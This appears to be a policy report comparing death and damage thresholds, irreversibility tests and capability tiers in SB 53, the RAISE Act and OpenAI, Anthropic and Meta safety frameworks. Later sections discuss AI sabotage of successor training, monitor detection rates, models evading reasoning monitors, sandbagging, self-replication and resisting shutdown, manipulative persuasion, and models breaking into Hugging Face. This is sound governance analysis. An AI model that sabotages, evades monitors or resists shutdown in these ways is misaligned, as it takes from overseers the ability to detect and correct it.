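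The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have since changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The number and location of incidents help to establish breadth, but to judge reversibility, officials would also need to know what the companies and the victims have been unable to restore.

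The Commission has limited capacity to check developers' answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk also describes, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computing power and evaluation results.

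## Death and damage thresholds in laws and company policies

The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum loss, but two American states have set minimums in deaths, injuries and dollars. OpenAI's two definitions of serious harm differ by a factor of roughly a hundred. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has replaced its figures with verbal descriptions.

The table compares state laws with company documents. The laws are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended by Senate bill *S. 8828*. The company documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

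| Document | Term | People | Money | Single incident only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
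| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | No |

### How California and New York define catastrophic risk

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

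A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets four conditions:

1. **Likelihood.** The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. **Contribution.** The developer's work on the model, or its use or release of the model, would materially contribute to the harm.
3. **Size.** A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
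4. **Conduct.** In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Under the law, deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet it. Damage has a separate threshold, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither.

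The conduct condition excludes some very large losses. A cyberattack that causes $5 billion in damage does not count if criminals direct the model step by step, because the attack has human oversight. An earlier draft would have covered this attack because its list of dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack. That draft appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing. The draft set the floor at more than 100 people and counted losses from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

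By September, legislators had halved the number of people in the threshold and removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, but does not specifically mention this phrase. It also notes that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property loss.

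New York amended its law in a similar way. The New York State Senate's earlier text defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment lets a developer use one definition of catastrophic risk in both states.

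### Why OpenAI has two definitions

Some developers had safety policies before any law required them. METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities OpenAI tracks and what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Other safeguards deal with lesser harms.

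OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework to show regulators that it meets its legal obligations. The document serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU's Code of Practice requires. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the higher threshold requires 40 times as many casualties and 200 times as much money. That difference is reasonable if meeting each threshold has different consequences. Publishing a risk assessment is a fairly small burden for a developer, so a law can require it for a risk of 51 deaths. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may have to stop developing a model that reaches the highest capability level until adequate safeguards exist.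 A company would want to reserve that response for much larger harms.

The two definitions lead to much the same tests. For biological and chemical threats, both documents set one level for models that can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat, and a higher level for models that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The highest levels for cyberattacks are also almost identical. This similarity makes sense because OpenAI tests what a model can do, and a model that could help a novice kill 60 people with a pathogen could probably help kill thousands. The lower floor changes the written definition more than it changes the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

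OpenAI's governance framework mentions only fatalities, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's size condition but not OpenAI's figure. The difference probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI gives the figure as an example and separately says that the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. OpenAI also uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's category and California's, which adds another meaning to an already confusing term.

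### How Anthropic moved from numbers to words

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described catastrophic risks as those where a model directly causes "large scale devastation". The policy's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the same orders of magnitude that OpenAI later adopted.

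Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied more on descriptions of capabilities. The glossary in version 2.2 (2025) has no entry for catastrophic risk. That version tied stronger safeguards to capabilities such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.4, which appears to be the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, catastrophic risk generally means the worst harms that advanced AI could cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, not as any law defines it, and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

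Anthropic does not object to numerical thresholds in legislation. It supported SB 53, and its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, recommends a definition in line with California's. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each have one document for regulators and another for their own priorities, but only OpenAI's own policy still includes a figure.

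The wording in Anthropic's policy keeps an accident that kills 60 people out of the same category as human extinction, but outsiders can't easily check whether a risk belongs in that category. If a cyberattack closed a continent's banks for two weeks, economists could estimate the cost and compare it with OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the attack had fundamentally destabilised a global system.

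### The comparison with COVID-19

One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to models that could replace the scarce human experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm. Anthropic defines these in a footnote as weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

COVID-19 killed millions of people, and it also closed schools, overwhelmed hospitals and disrupted trade. Unlike a count of deaths, a benchmark based on the whole pandemic includes all of these harms, and it doesn't require putting a price on a death or a lost year of school.

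The COVID-19 benchmark also comes closer than the numerical floors to singling out unbounded harm. A nerve agent released in a crowded station might kill thousands of people, far above SB 53's threshold, but the victims would not pass it on. Few weapons other than a contagious pathogen could have consequences on the scale of COVID-19. Still, the benchmark describes the size of the outcome, not its mechanism, so it identifies spreading harms only indirectly.

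The comparison with COVID-19 is also less precise than it seems, because the pandemic's consequences depended partly on lockdowns and on vaccines that became available within about a year. An assessor therefore has to assume a response before judging whether a new pathogen is comparable. The threshold is also very high. An engineered outbreak could kill 100,000 people, 2,000 times California's floor, and still fall well short of COVID-19's death toll.

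### A 60-death accident and a pandemic

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 has no higher category for larger death tolls. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that an AI agent will evade its operator's control at a chemical plant and cause an explosion that kills 60 workers. It also covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help to someone who releases a contagious pathogen and kills ten million people, about 170,000 times as many.

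This is mostly acceptable for a transparency law. The legislators had to decide which risks the public should hear about, and the public should hear about both. The law also lets developers use several tiers when they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so a careful company can treat the pandemic more seriously. But a company could also put both in one tier and still comply. If its report then said that catastrophic risk was low, readers would not know which kind of event the company meant.

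SB 53 also doesn't say how likely a risk has to be to count as "material." Suppose the explosion has a 1-in-100 chance of happening and the pandemic a 1-in-100,000 chance. The expected number of deaths is then 0.6 for the explosion and 100 for the pandemic. A developer that judged materiality by likelihood alone could assess the explosion and leave out the pandemic. To avoid this, it would also have to consider how far each harm could exceed the floor.

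A floor based on harm can also delay a warning. SB 53 separately lists "critical safety incidents" that developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some have a much lower floor than 50 people. For example, developers must report the theft of a model's weights if it results in a single death or bodily injury. The July draft required developers to report any theft of weights, but legislators later limited the requirement to thefts that cause harm.

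As a result, a developer in California could know that thieves had copied its most dangerous model and still have no duty under this category to tell the state until someone was hurt. By then the thieves could have made copies that nobody could recall. The EU's Code of Practice handles this better because its five-day deadline for reporting such thefts does not depend on injury. Anthropic's proposals for governments would also require developers to report the theft itself.

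### Ten thousand frauds and the single-incident rule

Suppose an AI agent working without supervision tricks 10,000 people into sending it $200,000 each. The total is $2 billion, twice California's floor, and the law's list of conduct includes theft by false pretense. But if each fraud is a separate incident, none qualifies, because each is only one five-thousandth of the floor and the law doesn't add separate incidents together.

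SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that one agent carrying out one plan is a single incident. The bill's history makes this harder to argue. The July draft would have covered the frauds as a "scheme, or course of conduct", but legislators deleted that phrase, and a court might infer that they no longer wanted to include the frauds.

The table compares this case with three others, assuming that each meets the law's other conditions and that a court would treat separate frauds as separate incidents.

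| Case | Total loss | Above California's floor? | Above the Preparedness Framework's floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft of $1.2 billion from a bank | $1.2 billion | Yes | No |
| A self-spreading computer worm that does $20,000 of damage to each of 100,000 machines | $2 billion | Yes | No |
| 10,000 frauds of $200,000 each | $2 billion | No | No |
| 1 million frauds of $200,000 each | $200 billion | No | Yes |

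In the last row, enough small frauds can together exceed OpenAI's threshold without reaching California's, even though OpenAI's is far higher. This is because California's threshold applies to a single incident, and OpenAI's has no such rule. OpenAI applies other criteria before it decides to track a risk, so it might still leave these frauds out.

A good argument for the rule is that it gives some priority to harms that spread by themselves over bounded harms that somebody has to repeat. One release of a pathogen can cause all the deaths in a pandemic, and one launch of a worm can cause all the damage it does. Someone committing repeated frauds has to succeed each time, which gives banks and the police a chance to notice the pattern and stop it. Without such a limit, ordinary crime would eventually exceed every threshold, because small losses could be added up over years.

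But the rule separates the two kinds of harm only roughly, since the bank theft and the chemical explosion are both bounded and both count. It can also give more weight to the more recoverable loss, because a large bank might survive losing $1.2 billion while many of the 10,000 fraud victims would never rebuild their savings.

The argument for the rule also depends on repetition taking time. A human fraudster might need years to deceive 10,000 people, but an AI agent could contact them all at once and collect the money before the first victim complained. The legislators could address this by combining all losses caused by the same model and method within a fixed period, such as 30 days. That would include fast automated campaigns but still exclude ordinary crime, where losses accumulate slowly.

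### How well the reasons for floors hold up

The usual reasons for a numerical threshold are that it makes the law predictable, focuses attention on the worst harms and relies on things people can count.

Numerical thresholds make SB 53 only slightly more predictable. Officials can establish after an incident whether 49 or 51 people died, but developers mostly apply the law's definition before anything has happened, and no forecast of a hypothetical attack can distinguish 45 deaths from 55. Developers also have to interpret "material", "serious injury" and "single incident", which the law doesn't define. Still, California's developers have more guidance than those in the EU, who have to decide what counts as a "significant" impact.

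The thresholds for computing power and revenue, which determine whether the law's main duties apply, give developers more certainty. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions behind these thresholds every year, considering how simple they are and whether outsiders can verify them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, and the $1 billion figure is not adjusted for inflation, so it will gradually cover smaller losses in real terms.

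Thresholds help developers and regulators focus on rare and serious harms by excluding everyday ones, but they don't rank the harms that remain. The lack of ranking matters more when the threshold is low, because a threshold of 50 people includes events the size of an industrial accident, whereas most harms above OpenAI's higher threshold would be national or international disasters.

Measurability is the weakest of the three reasons, because it leads people to leave out harms they can't count, such as a rigged election. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, partly because the EU's Code of Practice requires it, but OpenAI currently estimates probability and severity only for the framework's other three risks. It says its approach to assessing manipulation is at an early stage, and the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion don't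 help with that assessment.

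## Irreversibility as a test in the OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic frameworks

A threshold of 50 deaths, or of thousands, measures the size of a harm but not whether it can be repaired. OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework only if the resulting harm would be severe and also "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta had published almost the same test about two months earlier. Anthropic applies the idea of irreversibility to sabotage by an AI system, which may hurt nobody at first but permanently raise the odds of a later disaster.

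### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI divides the capabilities that concern it into two main groups. For a Tracked Category, it tests models before release and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a set level of capability. For a Research Category, it studies the threat and looks for ways to measure it, but sets no such levels. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

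| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario reaches OpenAI's floor for severe harm |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those available in 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in those hands |
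| Instantaneous or irremediable | The severe harm comes at once, or nothing feasible would remedy it |

Only "severe" and the fifth criterion describe the harm itself. "Plausible" and "measurable" describe how well OpenAI understands the threat, and "net new" describes what AI adds to it.

OpenAI's fifth criterion is that, once the outcome has occurred, its severe harms are either "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

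The word "inevitable" suggests that the criterion concerns whether anyone can still intervene after things start to go wrong and before the severe harm is complete. They cannot if the harm is immediate, which leaves no time to act, or irremediable, which may leave time but no measure that works. "Irremediable" probably doesn't have its human rights meaning here. Under the UN test a single death is irremediable, so any harm that killed thousands of people would meet the criterion automatically, and the criterion would exclude little except economic damage.

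### What passes the fifth criterion and what fails

Either half of the fifth criterion is enough to meet it, so a harm fails only if it is both slow and repairable. The examples in this table illustrate only that criterion, and some might fail one of the other four.

| | People could still remedy it | Nobody could remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt at once** | Passes: a cyberattack closes a country's banks until engineers restore them a week later | Passes: attackers release a nerve agent in a crowded station |
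| **Felt slowly** | Fails: workers who rely on AI gradually lose a skill that retraining would restore | Passes: a virus with no treatment spreads for months before its carriers fall ill |

Both harms in the top row are bounded. The nerve agent can poison only the people it reaches, and the bank closure ends when the systems come back. Some unbounded harms would fail the test, such as a computer worm that spread slowly to every connected machine over several years and did damage that engineers could undo.

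Including sudden, capped harms makes sense in a policy about prevention. If an attack does all its damage in an hour, the developer can reduce that damage only beforehand, even if society recovers fully and learns from it. But the criterion then combines two concerns, that a harm leaves no time to respond while it is happening and that it may be impossible to undo afterwards. When OpenAI puts a capability in a Tracked Category, readers can't tell which concern applied unless OpenAI explains it.

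How this test applies to a pandemic depends heavily on interpretation. The first victims of an engineered virus might fall ill within days, but the deaths would build up over months, and quarantine or vaccines could prevent many of them. Whether that harm is "inevitable" depends on how well governments have prepared. OpenAI describes the worst biological threats as involving millions of deaths and "few available societal safeguards", so it presumably counts them as irremediable. If countries could produce a vaccine against any new virus within weeks, the same virus might no longer count as irremediable.

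### Why OpenAI tracks self-improvement but not nuclear weapons

OpenAI's decisions show how the five criteria work in combination.

| Capability | Status since April 2025 | OpenAI's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | It could make weapons easier to create and use |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | It could let attackers operate on a larger scale |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | The risk is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
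| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | OpenAI's account of the threat is not mature enough |
| Persuasion | Neither | It does not fit the criteria, and much of the solution lies with society |

Self-improvement is an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its staff could detect and control them, until people could no longer reliably control the system. It calls the acceleration "hard-to-track" and its consequences hard to predict. The acceleration does not kill anyone directly, but the resulting loss of oversight could be irremediable and lead to many different harms.

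A nuclear explosion fits the fifth criterion better than any harm OpenAI tracks, since it is both immediate and impossible to undo. OpenAI nevertheless classes nuclear risk only as a Research Category. Building a working weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. These requirements make the risk hard to measure and perhaps less plausible, but the harm would still be irreversible. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons, and says it will work with the US government on assessing the risk.

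Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and obtain resources while committing crimes that together cause severe harm. It is the closest risk on OpenAI's list to a self-spreading harm, because each copy can make more copies. OpenAI excludes autonomous replication from its Tracked Categories because it has not yet worked out the threat in enough detail, but it plans to add it.

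The other three Research Categories are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use) and undermining safeguards. The last two mostly make other dangers harder to detect or prevent. OpenAI lists some possible responses for these categories. For example, if a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI can assume a cautious upper limit on its abilities instead of trusting the test result.

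A company needs some way to measure a capability before it can set a level that triggers safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly describes Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations. But requiring both measurability and irreversibility works badly for harms that nobody understands well. Those harms are the most dangerous to learn about from experience, yet under OpenAI's rule the lack of understanding is a reason to exclude them from the main system. OpenAI could instead track any severe harm that seems irremediable and use cautious upper limits, as it already can for sandbagging, until better tests exist.

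Meeting the fifth criterion also does not lead to stronger protections against a capability. At the lower of OpenAI's two capability levels, self-improvement requires only security controls, such as protection against theft of the model. Cybersecurity requires those controls plus safeguards against misuse and against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Self-improvement, the category OpenAI singles out as potentially irremediable, therefore has the fewest requirements of the three at this level. As in the EU's Code of Practice, irreversibility helps determine whether a risk gets attention, but not how much attention it gets.

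### What OpenAI took from Meta

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's framework informed the criteria "in part". Meta (2025) listed four criteria in version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework and aimed to cover risks that met all four.

| Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate | Plausible: a causal path | OpenAI moves testing into a criterion of its own |
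| No separate criterion | Measurable | New in OpenAI's list |
| Catastrophic: large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Severe: above a floor in deaths, grave injuries or dollars | OpenAI adds figures and drops irreversibility |
| Net new: not possible with existing tools | Net new: not possible with existing tools and without frontier AI | OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a baseline |
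| Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable | Almost identical wording |

Meta's severity criterion required a catastrophic harm to be at least "potentially irreversible", even if it was sudden. OpenAI left that condition out. A week-long closure of a country's banks could therefore meet both of OpenAI's criteria for the harm itself if it cost enough, but on a strict reading it would fail Meta's unless some of the damage might be permanent. The two tests would usually give the same result, though, because almost any large disaster might leave some permanent damage.

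OpenAI starts with a capability and asks what harm it could cause, while Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, works out how someone could bring it about and then tests whether a model would help. Meta defends this order by arguing that capabilities will keep changing but the outcomes people want to prevent are more stable.

This approach should make irreversibility easier to judge, because an outcome is more specific than a capability. But Meta's first cybersecurity outcome doesn't fit its criteria well. An AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help, for example to demand a ransom or steal the company's most valuable trade secrets. The company could recover from the ransom attack with good backups, but it could not make stolen secrets confidential again, so that loss might be irremediable. In both cases the harm is limited to one company,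 so it is hard to see how a single attack would be "large scale" and "devastating". The outcome belongs on the list mainly because a cheap, automated attack is easy to repeat, and repetition is not one of the four criteria.

In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a renamed and expanded version of the company's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework still starts from catastrophic outcomes, and it adds loss of control to the two earlier areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It also lowers the threshold for the model's role. Meta previously asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, and now asks whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. A model that gives an attacker a great deal of help could meet the new standard even if the attacker had other options.

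Meta also sets aside some potentially catastrophic outcomes that need more research before they can be "rigorously measured". This resembles OpenAI's Research Categories and creates the same difficulty, because a harm can be irreversible before anyone knows how to test for it.

### Anthropic's threshold for sabotage

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent of the fifth criterion, but it includes irreversibility in its threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Under version 3.4, a system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive, and it could plausibly commit sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" (Anthropic).

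OpenAI's and Meta's tests apply to losses that nobody can reverse, while Anthropic's applies to increases in risk that nobody can reverse. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe in the coming decades is 1%, and an AI system secretly changes how its developer trains the next model, raising that chance to 3%. The world is worse off because the risk is two percentage points higher, but an incident database that scored actual harm would record nothing, since nobody has been hurt and perhaps nobody ever will be.

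Releasing a model's weights is similar because it also permanently changes what could happen next. But a developer announces the release, unlike a saboteur, which would try to hide what it had done.

Anthropic expects this threat to arise first inside AI companies. A model that writes code, trains other models and helps test them could influence its successors and distort the evidence about their safety. The threat could later extend to systems that governments use.

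In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic says developers should show that their models cannot carry out "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed) sabotage". It probably links the two because people can usually repair the damage they find. If engineers discover that a model has tampered with its successor's training, they can discard the successor, train it again from clean data and repeat the safety tests. In the example, the chance of catastrophe would return to about 1%. If nobody notices the tampering, the damaged successor may go on to help train the model after it.

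Detection therefore limits expected harm here, much as recovery does elsewhere. If monitors caught nine out of ten such acts in time, the expected increase in the example would fall from two percentage points to 0.2. Detection is also something developers can work on in practice, because a company can plant test sabotage in its own systems and count how often its monitors find it, whereas it can't easily measure the odds of a global catastrophe.

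The word "generally" in Anthropic's wording is important, because the two ideas come apart in several ways:

- **People notice too late.** If a model copies its own weights to outside computers, its developer may discover this the next day and still be unable to recover the copies.
- **People notice only part of it.** Engineers who find one hidden flaw can't be sure that it was the only one, and may have to distrust years of earlier test results.
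- **People notice but do not act.** A company under commercial pressure might decide that retraining an expensive model is not worth the delay.
- **Nobody notices, but the change disappears anyway.** A developer might abandon the damaged model for unrelated reasons.

The first three exceptions are dangerous because a developer that measured only detection would overestimate its safety. Detection has to come early enough, reveal enough and lead to action.

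Detection is also getting harder. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than an earlier model at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and more often showed signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. He adds that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. In its own plan, Anthropic expects to keep making a strong case that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, but it will not guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A capable saboteur would try to corrupt the evidence used to show that no sabotage had occurred.

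### Does a risk have to meet every criterion?

Under OpenAI's test, a threat counts only if OpenAI has named it in advance and shown that it meets every criterion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is a doomed approach. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate category. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI has to identify a new threat and then revise the framework.

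Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. If OpenAI's assessors correctly recognise each criterion 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a risk that meets all five will pass only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Requiring every criterion keeps the list short and manageable, but it also makes assessors more likely to wrongly exclude a risk than to wrongly include one, which is the worse mistake when the harm is irreversible.

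OpenAI can reply that it has to build and maintain tests for every category it tracks, and nobody can build a test for an unspecified danger. Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic of the framework who follows AI companies' safety policies, agrees. He writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the "unknown unknowns" category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. An empty category does little good, but Mowshowitz's complaint is much stronger for autonomous replication, because OpenAI has named and defined that danger and described what it would do about it.

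Coggins and co-authors criticise how few risks OpenAI's framework covers. Its three Tracked Categories correspond to roughly two of the 24 subdomains in the MIT Repository, because biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks all fall into one subdomain and self-improvement fits best under another, dangerous capabilities. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe by 2030 in 18 of the 24 subdomains under business as usual.

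OpenAI says its other safeguards deal with less severe harms. That is a fair answer for chatbot errors or toxic content, but it is less convincing for the concentration of power, which the surveyed experts rated almost as severe as weapons. Concentration of power might well be irremediable, but it would be hard to measure, which is enough to exclude it under OpenAI's rule.

### Harms that stop people from repairing them

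Mowshowitz accepts the purpose of the fifth criterion. He writes that if people can deal with a harm after it starts and muddle through, that is a good reason to leave it out. But he thinks OpenAI is bad at judging which harms people can handle this way, and his main example is persuasion.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk. A model at the highest risk level could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, saying that persuasion does not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the issue through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse.

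OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion fails. Mowshowitz infers that it must be the fifth, since the effects of persuasion build up gradually and people can in theory change their minds back. He objects that a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people not to correct the problem, or convince them that the AI was not especially persuasive. The harm would then be permanent because nobody would want to use the remedy.

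As this argument shows, people usually overlook part of what reversibility depends on. Repair requires someone who notices the damage, wants to fix it and is able to. A flood leaves all three conditions in place, so the victims can start to rebuild. Extreme persuasion would undermine people's wish to repair the damage, and the sabotage in Anthropic's threshold would undermine their ability to notice it. OpenAI could cover such cases under its existing criterion by taking into account the people who must do the repairing, because a measure that nobody will adopt is not really "feasible".

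How urgent this is depends on how persuasive AI models can become. Stein-Perlman thinks OpenAI was right to drop persuasion, although he is somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. If models can only shift opinions slightly, voters and journalists can argue back, and OpenAI's view that society should handle persuasion is reasonable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still covers harmful manipulation, to meet the EU's requirements (OpenAI).

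### Misuse that a developer can stop

Stein-Perlman makes a different argument about reversibility, which suggests that OpenAI worries too much about some of the risks it tracks. When a company offers a model only through an API, customers use the model while it stays on the company's computers, so the company can withdraw it after clear misuse. He expects that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone manages a large-scale attack. He therefore considers biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for such models. He is more concerned about misaligned models inside the company, and tentatively wishes that internal use of a model with strong self-improvement abilities triggered safeguards against misalignment.

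His argument amounts to a defence of trial and error, and it works well for attacks that each do limited harm and have to be repeated. If a model helps criminals break into one company at a time, and OpenAI withdraws it after the fifth break-in, the damage stops there because each new break-in would need the model.

Withdrawing a model limits harm only when the harm depends on continued access to the model, so it works much less well for a contagious pathogen. Withdrawal after the first release of the pathogen would stop the next attacker but not the virus already spreading. The first misuse could also be the large-scale one, since an outbreak that starts with a single case may look like an ordinary illness until it has grown. An attacker who had already saved the model's instructions would also still have them.

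Stein-Perlman's argument also applies only while the developer controls every copy of the model. Meta wrote its 2025 framework with open releases in mind and said it intended to continue them. In its 2026 policy, Meta distinguishes open from closed releases and promises to update its public risk report if a closed model becomes open. Reassessing the model then is sensible, because the same misuse risk could move from the table's repairable column to its irreparable one even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

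### Whether OpenAI's criteria are still in force

OpenAI introduced the Preparedness Framework in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That beta version already had tracked risk categories, but OpenAI added the five criteria in version 2, on 15 April 2025. Version 2 also separated self-improvement from "model autonomy" into its own category, moved the rest of "model autonomy" and nuclear risk to the Research Categories, and removed persuasion.

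On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest capability levels in the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the announcement came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and after a finding that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the top level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

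OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by late November. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's cybersecurity rating under the existing framework. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was working on a framework for the safety of training runs, which may or may not be the same project. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assessed the company's newest models against the same three Tracked Categories. The categories were therefore still in use, and the criteria behind them probably were too.

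OpenAI's decision not to track autonomous replication is the one most in need of review. In April 2025, OpenAI could argue that the threat was too poorly understood to track. Since then, its models have broken into another company's systems, and Axios reports that Anthropic found evidence of similar breaches by its models during testing. Breaking into a system is one step in autonomous replication, though a model would also have to survive and multiply there. OpenAI can now use real incidents to build the threat model it said it lacked.

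## Capability tiers and what a higher tier measures

A capability tier is a level defined by what a model can do or help someone do, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical, for the capabilities it tracks. In biology, Critical mostly means a larger potential loss than High, but this is much less clear in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

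### From a feared harm to a tier

The biological tiers show how the process works:

1. **Threat model.** OpenAI describes a severe harm and a way someone could cause it, such as a terrorist with little training releasing a known pathogen.
2. **Capability.** It picks an ability that would make this harm much more likely. For High, the ability is giving meaningful help to people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools they had in 2021.
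3. **Evaluation.** It runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have the ability. Experts, laboratory studies or outside testers can provide further evidence.
4. **Tier.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and judges whether the model has reached a tier.
5. **Safeguards.** A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

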